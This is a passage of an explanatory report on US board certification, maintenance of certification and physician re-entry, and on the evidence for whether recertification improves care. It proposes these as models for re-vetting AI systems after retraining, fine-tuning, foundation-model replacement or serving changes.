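# Maintenance of certification and physician re-entry as models for re-vetting modified AI systems

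## How physicians keep a board certificate, and what counts as a modified AI system

To keep a board certificate, a physician in the United States must complete maintenance of certification (MOC), which requires holding a licence in good standing, earning continuing education credits and passing tests at set intervals. The specialty boards that run MOC now call it continuing certification. Physician re-entry is a doctor's return to clinical work after a long absence for reasons other than discipline or impairment. In both cases, an institution must decide whether an approval the doctor earned in the past still holds.

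Suppose a hospital has tested a program that drafts discharge summaries, checked its output for a year and come to trust it. Then a changed version arrives, perhaps under the same product name. The approved version is the predecessor, and the version meant to replace it is the successor. Re-vetting means deciding again, on new evidence, whether the successor may keep the predecessor's permissions. Hospitals and software developers now face this decision with AI systems. American medicine has re-examined its specialists for more than fifty years, and some of that experience may carry over. How much carries over depends on what the boards reassess and on whether an AI system changes in anything like the way a physician does.

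### Who grants a licence, a certificate and hospital privileges

An American specialist usually works under three permissions, and a different body controls each.

A physician's licence comes from a state government, whose medical board can restrict, suspend or revoke it. Nobody may practise medicine without one. The licence itself does not confine a psychiatrist to psychiatry. Price, an officer of the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), describes it in *Clarifying the Difference Between Medical Licensure and Board Certification* as a sign that a physician has met minimum requirements for the "undifferentiated practice of medicine". ABMS is the umbrella body for 24 specialty boards. State requirements for a licence vary, but according to ABMS (2025) they generally include one year of training beyond medical school.

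Board certification is voluntary and narrower than a licence. A physician trains in a specialty for three to seven years and then takes the examination of a private specialty board, which certifies those who meet its standard. *Best Practices for Longitudinal Assessment in Continuing Certification* (2025) reports that nearly one million physicians have obtained a certificate from one of the 24 boards, and close to 800,000 have maintained it. The issuing board can withdraw a certificate for misconduct or missed requirements. Boards expect an unrestricted licence and rely on the state's findings, but they make their own decisions. ABMS's *Standards for Continuing Certification* (2021) require a board to weigh the facts of each case before it acts. A doctor may keep the certificate despite a licence restricted because of a physical disability, or lose it over conduct that led to no state action.

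Privileges are a hospital's permission for a practitioner to do particular things there, such as perform a given operation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2019), the medical staff examine each candidate's credentials and make a recommendation, and the governing body makes the appointment. The staff must then appraise their members periodically. According to an older memo from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, this means evaluating each practitioner individually for current competence in the privileges granted. The Joint Commission (2023), which accredits hospitals, also requires ongoing monitoring. Each department chooses which data to collect, and the hospital uses the results to decide whether to continue, limit or revoke a privilege.

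Much of the certificate's practical importance comes from hospitals that require it. In 2018 an association of hospital credentialing staff and two partner organisations surveyed the people who check doctors' credentials. ABMS (2024), in a review of research on its own programme, reports that 71% of the 850 respondents worked at hospitals that required certification and 40% at hospitals that required maintenance of certification (MOC). More than 40% permitted exceptions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) forbids hospitals to make privileges depend solely on certification by a specialty body.

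The federal rules allow a hospital to rely on another hospital's privileging decision instead of making its own only when it buys telemedicine care from that hospital's physicians. The hospitals must have a written agreement, and the physician must hold privileges at the distant hospital and a licence that the patients' state issues or recognises. The receiving hospital must also review the physician's performance and send the results to the distant hospital, including all complaints and all adverse events caused by the remote care.

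### From lifetime certificates to renewable ones

Specialty certification in the United States began with ophthalmology in 1916, and for decades most certificates lasted for life. A board could revoke one for misconduct or problems with a physician's licence, but otherwise assumed that specialists kept their knowledge current. The American Board of Family Medicine instead issued certificates with an end date from its founding, a step that the American Board of Medical Specialties dates to 1968. The boards wrote common guidelines for recertification in 1973. The American Board of Emergency Medicine required recertification from its founding in 1979, and between 1980 and 1995 all the boards adopted plans for periodic retesting.

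The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies more than a quarter of US physicians, began offering voluntary recertification in 1969. Peri and Eisenberg (2025), in *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*, report that fewer than 10% of eligible physicians took part. From 1990, ABIM issued certificates that lasted ten years, and physicians had to requalify to stay certified.

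Physicians who earned lifetime certificates before the change kept them and are called grandfathered. ABIM promises on its *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment* page that they will never lose certification for missing an assessment requirement. They may join MOC if they wish, and a poor result does not affect their certification, though they remain answerable for their conduct. Two internists doing the same work can therefore hold the same certificate on different terms because one qualified in 1989 and the other in 1990. Researchers later made use of this difference.

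ABMS gives several reasons for making maintenance of certification compulsory. Knowledge and skill decline with time since training, medicine changes, and physicians, especially the weakest, judge their own gaps badly. The last point is the main argument against a voluntary system, since the doctors who most need a test may be the least likely to ask for one. But ABMS has an obvious stake in the conclusion, and evidence that knowledge fades does not show that a recurring exam improves care.

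In 2000 the boards adopted MOC, which kept the exam and added requirements for professional conduct, continuous learning and quality improvement. By the mid-2000s all 24 boards issued only time-limited certificates. ABIM tightened its own programme in 2014, which set off a revolt among its physicians. In the same year the American Board of Anesthesiology started sending its members a few test questions at a time online. This became longitudinal assessment, in which physicians answer a few questions at frequent intervals over several years instead of taking one long exam. By 2023 every board offered some alternative to the ten-year exam, and 18 offered longitudinal assessment. The current ABMS standards, in effect since January 2024, require each board to decide on every certificate at a stated interval, which may be shorter than five years.

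### What an internist must do today

ABIM had nearly 300,000 certified physicians in autumn 2026, according to its *News and Notes*. ABIM currently requires three things of them.

The first requirement is professional standing, for which the board relies mostly on the state. ABMS describes professional standing as holding a current, valid and unrestricted licence and adhering to the board's principles of professionalism.

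Physicians must also earn 100 learning points every five years through courses, conferences, teaching and similar activities, according to ABIM's *MOC Requirements*. ABIM also used to require some points every two years, but dropped that rule around the start of 2025. Its president, Furman McDonald, said in Healio's *‘We’re listening’: ABIM axes ‘confusing’ MOC program requirement* (2025) that the rule "was adding no extra value."

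For the assessment, most internists choose between the traditional exam and the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment (LKA). ABIM's *Your Assessment Options* compares the two as follows.

| | Ten-year exam | LKA |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | One day every ten years | Every quarter for five years |
| Questions | Up to 240 | 30 a quarter, 600 in all, of which the physician must open at least 500 |
| Time allowed | 8 to 10 hours | 5 minutes a question, plus a reserve of 30 minutes a year |
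| Place | Approved test centre | Anywhere with an internet connection |
| Permitted help | UpToDate, an online clinical reference | Anything except another person |
| Feedback | By content area, with the score | After each question, with quarterly progress reports |
| Final result | Within three months of the last exam date | In the first quarter after the fifth year |
| Credits | 20 points an attempt | 0.2 points for each correct answer |

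ABIM and the American College of Cardiology run another route for cardiologists, which includes a yearly assessment. A few small specialties have had no LKA because it uses up far more questions than the long exam, and very few physicians would answer them.

Once a physician opens an LKA question, they have five minutes to select an answer before ABIM marks it wrong. Unopened questions expire at the end of the quarter and count towards the 100 that a physician may skip. Physicians spend less than two minutes on a question on average, and afterwards they see the correct answer, the reasoning behind it and references. Some questions are being tested for future use and do not count towards the score. ABIM also excludes any question that no longer has a single best answer because of new evidence. Five hundred correct answers earn 100 points, so a physician who gets five in six right can meet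 the whole learning requirement through the test alone, provided the two five-year cycles line up.

ABIM does not decide whether a physician passes until the end of the fifth year, when it compares the physician's score with a passing score. Practising physicians in the discipline help ABIM review the passing score from time to time, so it can change partway through a physician's cycle. Progress reports show how the physician is doing against the current passing score.

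A test that also teaches involves a compromise. According to *Best Practices for Longitudinal Assessment in Continuing Certification*, a defensible verdict requires secure and uniform conditions, whereas people learn better with detailed feedback and freedom over time and place. The article recommends a reliability coefficient of at least 0.80 out of a maximum of 1. Reliability is how consistently a test would score the same people under repeated conditions. Both of ABIM's formats use multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge and judgement. Neither involves watching a doctor treat a patient, so direct evidence about the doctor's work has to come from elsewhere, mainly the hospital.

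A certificate can also cover more than the work its holder does. Scope of practice means the tasks, patients and degree of independence that someone or something is approved for. An oncologist who mostly treats breast cancer can now choose an LKA with extra breast cancer questions, but the test still covers the core of the specialty, and passing it renews the certificate for all of medical oncology.

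An ABIM-certified physician who fails the ten-year exam or the LKA, or opens too few LKA questions, enters a grace year and stays certified during it if they meet the other requirements. They cannot use the LKA that year and must pass the ten-year exam before it ends, or ABIM lists them as not certified. The ten-year exam is then the faster way to regain certification. The LKA also works, but the physician remains uncertified for the five years it takes.

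ABIM reports that 99% of the 94,672 certificates due for assessment in 2025 met the requirement, 84,406 of them through the LKA. The 99% includes physicians in the middle of a five-year cycle and those who had just fallen short and entered the grace year, so it is not a pass rate. Because the LKA began in 2022 in most disciplines, nobody had received a five-year pass-or-fail decision in 2025, and the first are due in early 2027. All 1,111 LKA certificates that moved into the grace year did so because their holders had not kept up with the questions.

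The long exam gives a better idea of how hard the test is. Physicians passed it for 3,651 of 3,972 certificates in 2025, or about 92%, counting first attempts and grace-year attempts together. For 940 certificates, the holder had not met the requirement by the end of the grace year. The holder never took the exam in 820 of those cases and failed it in the other 120. Overall, MOC currently removes about one certificate in a hundred each year.

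### How an AI system changes

A working AI system consists of a model, written instructions, sources of information, tools and the software that runs them all. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, learned during training. Changing any part of the system can produce a successor.

Retraining means running the training process again, usually on newer data. A company that sells a sepsis alarm might do this every year with new patient records. The new model can have the same design as the old one but differ in every parameter. Even two runs on identical data will normally end with different parameters if they start from different random values.

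Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. A hospital might collect a few thousand discharge summaries in its house style and want the program to write like that. The developer defines a loss, L, which measures how far the model's output falls from those examples, and then repeats a small adjustment many times:

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. L measures the loss only on the new examples. The model uses the same parameters for every other task, and its performance on those tasks may change unless the developer adds something to preserve it, such as older examples. Some methods freeze the original parameters and train a small add-on instead. The add-on takes little storage and is easy to remove, but while it is active it can still affect answers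 on any subject.

Many medical products are built on a foundation model, a large general model made by another firm. When that firm retires a version, the product's maker has to switch to a new one. The product's name, screens and instructions may all stay the same even though the model that writes its text is entirely different. This is more like a new doctor replacing a colleague than the same doctor returning from a course.

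A developer can change a model's instructions or tools without changing its parameters. The developer might rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives before each task, connect it to a different collection of guidelines, or let it order laboratory tests when it previously only drafted text. Ordering tests expands the model's scope of practice, even if its summaries stay the same. Similarly, a surgeon with good results in one operation would still have to apply to the hospital for the privilege of performing a new one.

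Serving software runs the model on computers. To save money, an operator may store each parameter with less precision or reduce the amount of text the model can take in at once. The operator can also adjust how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. These changes have no obvious close parallel in physicians. None of them involves training, but they can change the model's answers. For example, a shorter text limit could cut the first week out of a long hospital record.

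A system can also go wrong without being modified, because the conditions in which it is used change. A new drug replaces an old one, or the hospital starts to admit a different mix of patients. Boards retest doctors because memory fades and because medicine changes, but only the second reason applies to unmodified software. A model left untouched for five years still has all its stored parameters, but medicine will have changed in that time.

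### Review by the calendar and review by change

Time-based review falls due on a set date, whether or not anything about the doctor or the work has changed. MOC works this way, and so does hospital reappointment. The Joint Commission's *Revised EP for Licensed Practitioner Evaluations* (2023) extended the reappointment interval from two years to three, a change expected to save money because each application costs an estimated $600 to $800.

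Change-based review starts when the person, the system or the task has changed. Re-entry review is closer to this model because physicians face it only after a break from practice, however many years they have worked, and may face it on their first day back. The match is only approximate, since boards define a long absence as a number of months or years, and that number varies between boards.

Hospitals use both methods on the same doctors. They run ongoing evaluations on a schedule, and a focused evaluation when a practitioner first receives a privilege. *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026) summarises inspection findings from 2025 which suggest that the scheduled evaluations can become a formality. Some hospitals had evaluated doctors only at reappointment, every two years, when the policy required evaluations twice a year. Others applied the same general measures, such as length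 of stay and readmissions, to every specialty and had no measures specific to anaesthesia or radiology. These are faults that inspectors cited, so they don't show how many hospitals evaluate doctors well, but they do show that a review can happen on time and still gather almost no information about the work being reviewed.

Reviewing physicians on a fixed schedule is reasonable because their knowledge changes gradually, and nobody can tell exactly when it slipped. A modification to an AI system happens at a known moment and can change everything about the system at once. A system could be replaced several times within one five-year cycle, and a good result from the week before an update is evidence about a system that no longer exists. Review triggered by changes therefore suits modified AI systems better, with scheduled review as a backstop for systems that stay the same while medicine changes.

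Re-vetting a modified AI system depends on somebody reporting the change. A physician's absence leaves a gap in a work history that any credentialing office can see. A hospital that uses a model over the internet may not notice when the supplier replaces the foundation model or changes the serving software, unless the contract requires the supplier to give notice. The telemedicine rule handles a similar problem through a written agreement, under which the hospital receiving the care reports harm to the hospital that vouched for the physician. A hospital using AI would also need the supplier to notify the ward before a new version goes into use.

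## Whether recertified physicians give better care: trials, cohorts and natural experiments

Researchers have much better evidence that physicians' knowledge fades than that compulsory retesting helps patients.

### How performance changes over a career

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, collected 59 articles that related doctors' age or years in practice to what they knew or how well they treated patients. The articles contained 62 evaluations. In 32 of them (52%), older or more experienced doctors did worse on every outcome. In another 13 they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest, and 13 evaluations found no relationship. Two found that performance improved at first and later declined. In the the remaining two, older or more experienced doctors did better, though in one of these only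 on some outcomes.

The results were most consistent for knowledge, where all 12 studies found a decline. In one, doctors under 40 were more likely than older doctors to believe in heart attack treatments that trials had shown to work, and less likely to believe in preventive lidocaine, which trials had discredited. So some of the older doctors' knowledge was out of date rather than forgotten.

Only seven of the studies looked at patients' health. The one the reviewers judged strongest covered 39,007 heart attack patients and found a 0.5% increase in mortality for every year since the treating doctor had graduated. Its standard error was 0.27%, so the estimate is borderline statistically significant. Choudhry and colleagues counted studies instead of pooling their results because the studies used too many different measures. This is a weakness, because a count gives a small survey the same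 weight as a large cohort. Few of the studies had set out to examine experience.

Older doctors may also attract sicker patients, which would make them look worse than they are. In *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017) avoided much of this problem by studying hospitalists, who treat only hospital inpatients and usually work in scheduled shifts. Which hospitalist a patient gets depends largely on when the patient arrives. The researchers compared doctors within the same hospital, using 736,537 admissions of patients aged 65 and over on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. The patients of older and younger doctors were similar in age, illness and other recorded characteristics.

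After statistical adjustment, 10.8% of patients died within 30 days when their doctor was under 40, compared with 11.1% for doctors in their forties, 11.3% for those in their fifties and 12.1% for those aged 60 or older. If the doctor's age caused the gap, moving 77 patients from the oldest group of doctors to the youngest would prevent one death. Readmissions did not vary with the doctor's age.

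The relationship between a doctor's age and patient deaths disappeared among doctors who treated more than about 200 inpatients a year. Among those who treated fewer than 90, the odds of a patient's death rose by 19% for every ten years of the doctor's age. Frequent practice may keep skills fresh, but it's also possible that doctors whose skills are slipping choose to see fewer patients, or that colleagues encourage them to.

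Tsugawa and colleagues compared doctors of different ages at one time instead of following the same doctors as they aged. Hospital medicine became a recognised specialty only in the 1990s, so many older hospitalists probably started in primary care, with different training. If training explains the gap between age groups, today's young hospitalists could keep their advantage for life without retesting. Tsugawa and colleagues raised this possibility and called their findings exploratory.

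The pattern also doesn't hold across medicine. Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 17 observational studies, 14 of them about surgeons. Patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, although the differences were inconsistent and often not significant. In the three studies of non-surgical care, younger doctors' patients did better. Another review, *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, pooled its studies and found about 14% higher mortality among patients of old surgeons than among patients of middle-aged ones. Differing definitions may explain some of the conflict, because the studies in Heybati and colleagues' review defined "older" surgeons using age cutoffs that ranged from 45 to 65.

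This evidence supports checking whether doctors are up to date. It gives less support to checking them all at the same interval, because a hospitalist who treats 300 patients a year seems to face a quite different risk of decline from one who treats 50.

### What happened when lifetime certificates ended

Doctors who recertified probably already differed from those who didn't, which makes it hard to measure the effect of MOC by simply comparing the two groups. A doctor who keeps up with every requirement may also follow up every test result, and that doctor's patients would do well with or without MOC.

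A randomised trial would solve this by letting chance decide who must recertify. ABIM unintentionally came close to running one, creating what economists call a natural experiment, when it stopped issuing lifetime certificates in 1990. Internists certified in 1989 kept theirs for life, while those certified in 1991 had to requalify by 2001. The internists had little choice about which rule applied to them, and apart from a two-year difference in age, the groups were largely similar.

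*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement and ambulatory care-sensitive hospitalizations* (JAMA, 2014) used those two groups of general internists. The researchers identified each group's Medicare patients in 2001 and compared their care before and after the 1991 group met the requirement. They measured quality by hospitalisations for conditions that better outpatient care might have prevented.

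| | Certified 1991, MOC required | Certified 1989, grandfathered |
|---|---|---|
| Internists | 956 | 974 |
| Medicare patients | 84,215 | 69,830 |
| Preventable hospitalisations per 1,000 patients a year, 1999–2000 | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| The same, 2002–2005 | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Cost per patient a year, 1999–2000 | $5,157 | $5,133 |
| The same, 2002–2005 | $7,633 | $7,793 |

Hospitalisations rose steeply in both groups, as one would expect when researchers follow the same elderly people for several years. What matters is whether they rose less among patients whose doctors had to recertify. The calculation, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts one group's rise from the other's:

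(61.8 − 37.9) − (61.4 − 37.0) = −0.5 per 1,000

Using their full statistical model, the researchers estimated a difference of 0.1 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.9), so they found no effect. A large effect is also unlikely, since even a fall of 1.7 per 1,000, the largest in the interval, would be less than 3% of the later rate.

Costs grew by $167 less per patient per year in the MOC group (interval $63.50 to $270.50), a difference equal to 2.5% of the average cost. ABMS attributes most of the saving to more efficient testing and patient management, and estimates the potential benefit at billions of dollars a year. If the saving holds up, it would be valuable, because patients in the MOC group had no more preventable hospitalisations than those in the comparison group, but it would not be an improvement in their health. Calculating the net saving would also require subtracting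 the cost of MOC itself, which *Cost Analysis of the American Board of Internal Medicine's Maintenance of Certification* estimated at $5.7 billion over ten years.

This design can show the effect of the requirement whether or not each doctor complied with it, which is what a policymaker needs to know. It assumes that the two groups' patients would have followed the same course without MOC. A second limitation is that the 1991 group knew from the start that an exam was coming, and some may have studied throughout the 1990s. Any benefit from that studying would already appear in the earlier figures, where the two groups look almost the same.

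In *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014), an interview about the study, the research team stressed that the results "neither rule out nor support" an effect on quality. That is fair for quality in general but too cautious for preventable hospitalisations, where the study ruled out a substantial improvement. The interview also noted that MOC had gained components and become more continuous since 2001.

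In the same issue of JAMA, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues published a smaller comparison, *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*. They used one year of records from four Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, where 71 internists with time-limited certificates and 34 with lifetime certificates provided primary care to 68,213 patients. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of ten standard measures, such as blood pressure control in diabetes and aspirin after a heart attack.

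With only 34 grandfathered doctors, some of those results are very imprecise. For colorectal cancer screening, the odds ratio was 0.95 (1 means no difference), with an interval from 0.89 to 1.01. For aspirin it was 0.98, but the interval ran from 0.58 to 1.68, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference in either direction. Finding no difference among 105 doctors at four hospitals also cannot show that none exists elsewhere. Teirstein, a critic of MOC, therefore overstated the result in comments that a rival certifying board posted alongside the paper, writing that it "completely and simply supports" the view that MOC has no impact on quality. Teirstein also complained that ABMS always leaves the paper out of its marketing, although ABMS does cite it in its review of the research.

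VA doctors also differ from those in private practice in ways that might hide an effect, and Hayes and colleagues called for research outside the VA and academic hospitals. Even so, neither of the two comparisons least affected by doctors' own choices found better care.

### What exam scores predict

Much of the later research examines exam scores instead of the requirement. It tests whether, among doctors who took the exam, those who scored higher also treat patients better.

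In an early study, Holmboe, a researcher at ABIM, divided internists into four groups by their MOC exam scores. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013) reviews the results. Patients of the top quarter were 17% more likely to receive all three recommended checks for diabetes, and women in their care were 14% more likely to have a mammogram. Rates of cholesterol testing in heart disease did not differ. Even doctors who scored above 600 delivered all three diabetes checks only 40% of the time.

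ABMS lists a number of later studies along the same lines:

- In 2021, ABIM researchers found that older patients of top scorers were less likely to receive drugs that geriatricians consider potentially inappropriate for them.
- When guidelines turned against routine opioids for new back pain, high scorers became less likely to prescribe them than low scorers.
- After outpatient visits for problems that doctors often misdiagnose, patients of high scorers had a 35% lower risk of death. Their risk of a hospital stay or emergency visit was 30% lower.

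ABMS also cites studies in seven specialties which found that state medical boards were less likely to discipline doctors who took part in MOC. In internal medicine, higher exam scores were associated with fewer and less serious disciplinary actions. Selection is a particular concern here, because careful doctors are likely both to keep their certificates and to stay out of trouble. Doctors can also lose their certificates because their licences were restricted, so unless researchers record certification status before the offence, they may mistake an effect of discipline for a cause.

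In a cohort study that ABMS also cites, Khatana and colleagues found no relationship between MOC participation and deaths within 30 days of a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. Peri and Eisenberg report on a review of 33 studies, of which 16 linked MOC to better outcomes, 14 found no link and three linked it to worse ones. They add that the studies were too poor in quality for firm conclusions.

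Since 2025, ABIM has published studies of its newer test, the LKA. One covered more than 4,000 hospitalists and 260,000 Medicare hospitalisations (ABIM, 2025). Patients of doctors in the top quarter of first-year scores had 8% lower seven-day mortality than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, or 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 hospitalisations. They also had 3.1 fewer readmissions per 1,000.

Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* reports that the second-highest and third-highest quarters also had fewer deaths than the bottom quarter, by 3.8 and 3.9 per 1,000. Almost the whole difference was therefore between the bottom quarter and everyone else. If that difference is real, the LKA might be useful for identifying doctors in difficulty, but not for ranking the rest.

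In a second LKA study, published in July 2026, ABIM researchers examined the use of 25 tests and treatments of little or no benefit among nearly 900,000 Medicare patients of 7,089 general internists. According to ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026), 28.6% of patients whose internists scored in the top quarter received at least one of these services in a year, against 31% of patients whose internists scored in the bottom quarter. Two tests accounted for much of the gap: a thyroid hormone test in patients already known to have an underactive thyroid, and prostate cancer screening in men aged 75 or older. The breakdown in HealthDay's *Greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (2026) shows a smaller gap for unnecessary imaging, 13.8% against 13.2%.

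Later in 2026, ABIM reported that endocrinologists with the highest LKA scores were more likely than low scorers to prescribe an important class of diabetes drugs after a guideline recommended it. This result and the opioid study's are the ones we would most want from a test of current knowledge, since both concern how quickly doctors respond when the standard of care changes.

### Why a good predictor may still be a poor requirement

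Nearly all the studies of exam scores address whether doctors who score well give better care, not whether requiring doctors to take the exam improves care. These are separate questions, because an exam could identify the doctors who give better care without improving the care any of them gives.

The LKA mortality study shows this clearly. It compared each doctor's score from the first year on the LKA with deaths in the two years *before* the doctor started, so the test could not have prevented those deaths. Yet ABIM headed its announcement with the words "associated with reduced post-hospitalization death", which a casual reader could easily take to mean that the LKA saves lives. Bradley Gray, the ABIM researcher who led the work, claimed more cautiously that the results support the score as "a signal of care quality".

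Sensible Medicine's critic considers it the study's most glaring flaw that deaths were measured before doctors took the test. This timing doesn't invalidate Gray's claim, because a doctor who knew a lot in 2023 probably also knew a lot in 2021, and measuring deaths first rules out the possibility that feedback from the test had changed the doctor's practice. But the objection is decisive for anyone who wants to use the study to determine whether to require the LKA.

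The critic also argues that a difference of 0.4 percentage points in deaths is "pure noise", because so many other people and events affect a patient who is ill enough to die within a week. This argument is less convincing, since the confidence interval, from 0.5 to 7.7 fewer deaths per 1,000, narrowly excludes zero. The complaint about flexible analysis is harder to answer. Researchers must choose which patients to include and which factors to adjust for, and the critic cites a team that analysed data on meat and mortality in about 1,400 reasonable ways and mostly found no effect. ABIM's researchers reported one main analysis. They could settle the question by running many others and publishing all the results.

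Scores and care may also have common causes. High scorers may get jobs at better hospitals, whose nurses and specialists would keep more patients alive under any doctor. The workplace may also affect the score. Weng, Van Parys and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists*, followed 2,714 internists who moved to a new region after training. About ten years later, those in regions where doctors provide the most services scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on the MOC exam than those in regions where doctors provide the fewest, even after adjustment for their original scores. They were also worse at recognising when the right answer was to do less. Internists' knowledge seems to depend on where they work as well as on time since training, and the same surroundings will shape how they treat patients.

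Many of the outcomes are also stand-ins for health. A doctor can provide every recommended mammogram and blood sugar test without the patient living longer. Even with these measures, the link to certification is often weak. In another study that Buscemi and colleagues review, a model that included MOC scores explained only 13% of the variation in doctors' diabetes care. They contrast this with the Joint Commission's introduction of standard performance measures in 2002, after which the share of heart attack patients given aspirin on admission rose from 78% to 93% over eight quarters. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other causes may have contributed, but the change is far larger than any that researchers have linked to certification.

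#### Who does the research

Board employees wrote much of this literature. The critic in Sensible Medicine counted three ABIM employees among the LKA mortality study's four authors and remarked that no journal would accept a drug trial staffed that way. Three of the low-value care study's four named authors work for ABIM, and the fourth, a Harvard professor, has received consulting fees from it. The board holds the exam scores, so outsiders can't easily do the same research without its help, but the conflict of interest remains. That conflict doesn't make the results wrong, and ABIM's researchers have published some that are inconvenient for the board, including the finding that around 30% of patients receive low-value care however well their doctor scores.

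The boards reply that they have started to fund outside work, and that people with no connection to ABIM reach similar conclusions. According to ABMS, its research foundation began funding independent researchers in 2024. In August 2026 ABIM publicised what it called an independent review, published in Academic Medicine by the University of Ottawa and the Medical Council of Canada. The review covered 44 studies and more than a million physicians, and linked stronger exam performance to lower patient mortality, better prescribing and fewer complaints. The council is independent of ABIM, but it has a stake in whether exams matter because it runs Canada's licensing exams, as its annual report, *Focused on Solutions, Leading with Confidence*, explains. The review also dealt with licensing and certification exams in general, and a link between scores on those exams and care is little evidence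 that doctors should have to retake them.

The score studies also don't show how care differs around the pass mark, because they compare doctors in the top and bottom quarters of scores. MOC removes only about 1% of certificates each year, mostly from doctors who never took the exam. Removing so few can't do much for patients by getting rid of weak doctors, so if MOC improves care, it must do so mainly by making the doctors who stay learn.

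Prediction matters more to a hospital deciding whether to accept a modified AI system than it does to the boards, because the hospital needs its test only to show how the modified system will perform, not to improve it. But the medical studies compare different doctors. They do not show that a doctor's care changes when that doctor's score changes. The hospital needs evidence closer to that, because it is comparing two versions of one product and their scores may differ only slightly.

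### What repeated testing teaches

Good experimental evidence shows that tests help people learn. Answering a question from memory strengthens the memory more than rereading the material does, and returning to the topic after a gap (spaced repetition) helps the memory last. ABMS cites this research as a reason for replacing the ten-year exam with frequent questions. Many doctors crammed under the old system, and Buscemi and colleagues reported that about three quarters of doctors began the process in the ninth year of the ten.

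In a randomised trial published in Academic Medicine in 2025, Price and colleagues showed some practising family physicians earlier questions again after a delay, while a control group saw no repeats. More than 26,000 physicians took part through an online self-assessment run by their specialty board. On a later test of retention, those who had seen repeats answered 58% of questions correctly, compared with 43% in the control group. On new questions about the same material, they answered 58% correctly, compared with 52%.

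The trial randomly assigned doctors to see the repeated questions, so diligence cannot explain the result. No other study of continuing certification described here deals with selection so well. The gain was much smaller on the new questions, though, which suggests that part of what the doctors remembered was tied to the original wording and may help less with real patients. The trial measured only the doctors' answers, so it does not show whether their care improved.

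Many doctors say the learning affects patient care. In ABIM's *Survey finds many physicians report learning and changing patient care* (2025), 95% of respondents reported learning from LKA questions, and 73% of general internists said the LKA had led them to change patient care or to intend to. The 73% includes doctors who only intended to change, and people who have just spent time on a compulsory programme have reasons to think it was worthwhile. Jonathan Vandergrift, the ABIM researcher who led the study of low-value care, treats it as an open question whether doctors who score low in the first year and then improve will go on to order fewer unnecessary services.

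ABIM could answer a narrow version of that question quite cheaply. It could send LKA questions about needless thyroid tests to a random half of its internists, then use Medicare records to compare how often each half orders those tests. The boards already use their tests to spread information. According to ABMS, the obstetricians' board used its test to send members material on the Zika virus during the outbreak, and several boards did the same with COVID-19. Adding a control group would be a small step. The critic in Sensible Medicine wants a larger trial that assigns doctors to either board testing or ordinary continuing education and measures their patients' outcomes. That would test the requirement itself, but it would need a board willing to excuse some doctors from MOC for years and risk its own programme on the result.

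The quality-improvement part of MOC has come closer to being tested in the clinic. Phillips and colleagues, as summarised by ABMS, compared a board's practice-improvement module, a Medicare payment incentive and the two combined, using 12 measures of care for diabetes and high blood pressure. Care improved in all three groups. The module may well have helped, but care also improved with the payment alone, so it is hard to argue that certification is the only way to get the improvement.

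### The United Kingdom's alternative

The United Kingdom reassesses its doctors without a regular exam. Since the end of 2012, the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors, has required them to revalidate, normally every five years. Revalidation is based on a yearly appraisal at work, where the doctor presents evidence about their whole practice, including training, quality-improvement work, serious incidents, complaints, and feedback from patients and colleagues. A senior doctor called a responsible officer reviews the appraisals and other information from the workplace, then makes a recommendation to the GMC. The stakes are higher than in MOC because a doctor who refuses to take part can lose the licence to practise, not just a certificate.

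This approach gets closer to a doctor's real work than multiple-choice questions can, but it depends on the appraiser's judgement and on evidence gathered largely by the doctor. Two evaluations for the GMC, a review by Keith Pearson in 2017 and a longer study by a group of universities in 2018, found that revalidation had made annual appraisal routine. Doctors disagreed about whether it had changed how they practised, and neither evaluation could establish an effect on patients' health. Britain introduced revalidation for all licensed doctors within a few years and exempted no generation, so researchers there had no comparison group like the internists of 1989.

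Workplace judgement does not always predict the quality of care better than exams do. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared newly trained American hospitalists' ratings from their training programmes with their scores on the first certification exam. The exam scores predicted how their hospital patients later fared, and the ratings did not, even though supervisors had watched these doctors at work for three years and seen far more than an annual appraiser does. The researchers were again mostly from ABIM. Training programmes may also hesitate to give a colleague a low rating, so the finding may reflect how supervisors fill in rating forms more than what they notice on the ward.

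## The dispute over maintenance of certification: costs, surveys, lawsuits and laws

Few internists recertified while ABIM left it optional, and their number fell from 3,355 in 1974 to 1,403 in 1986, according to *Maintenance of Certification* (Kempen, 2013), a polemic against the boards. Internists openly revolted in 2014, when ABIM turned an occasional exam into a continuous programme.

### The 2014 changes and the apology

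Until 2014, an internist with a ten-year certificate could ignore MOC for most of the decade. From January 2014, ABIM required internists to earn some points every two years and 100 every five. They also had to complete work on patient safety, survey their patients, and measure and try to improve part of their own practice. ABIM's website began to show whether each doctor was "meeting MOC requirements". This included grandfathered doctors, who could now appear to the public as falling short despite holding lifetime certificates.

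Paul Teirstein, a cardiologist in California, started a petition against the changes. It drew more than 22,000 signatures, according to Peri and Eisenberg. The signatories objected that the new work took too much time and that little evidence supported it.

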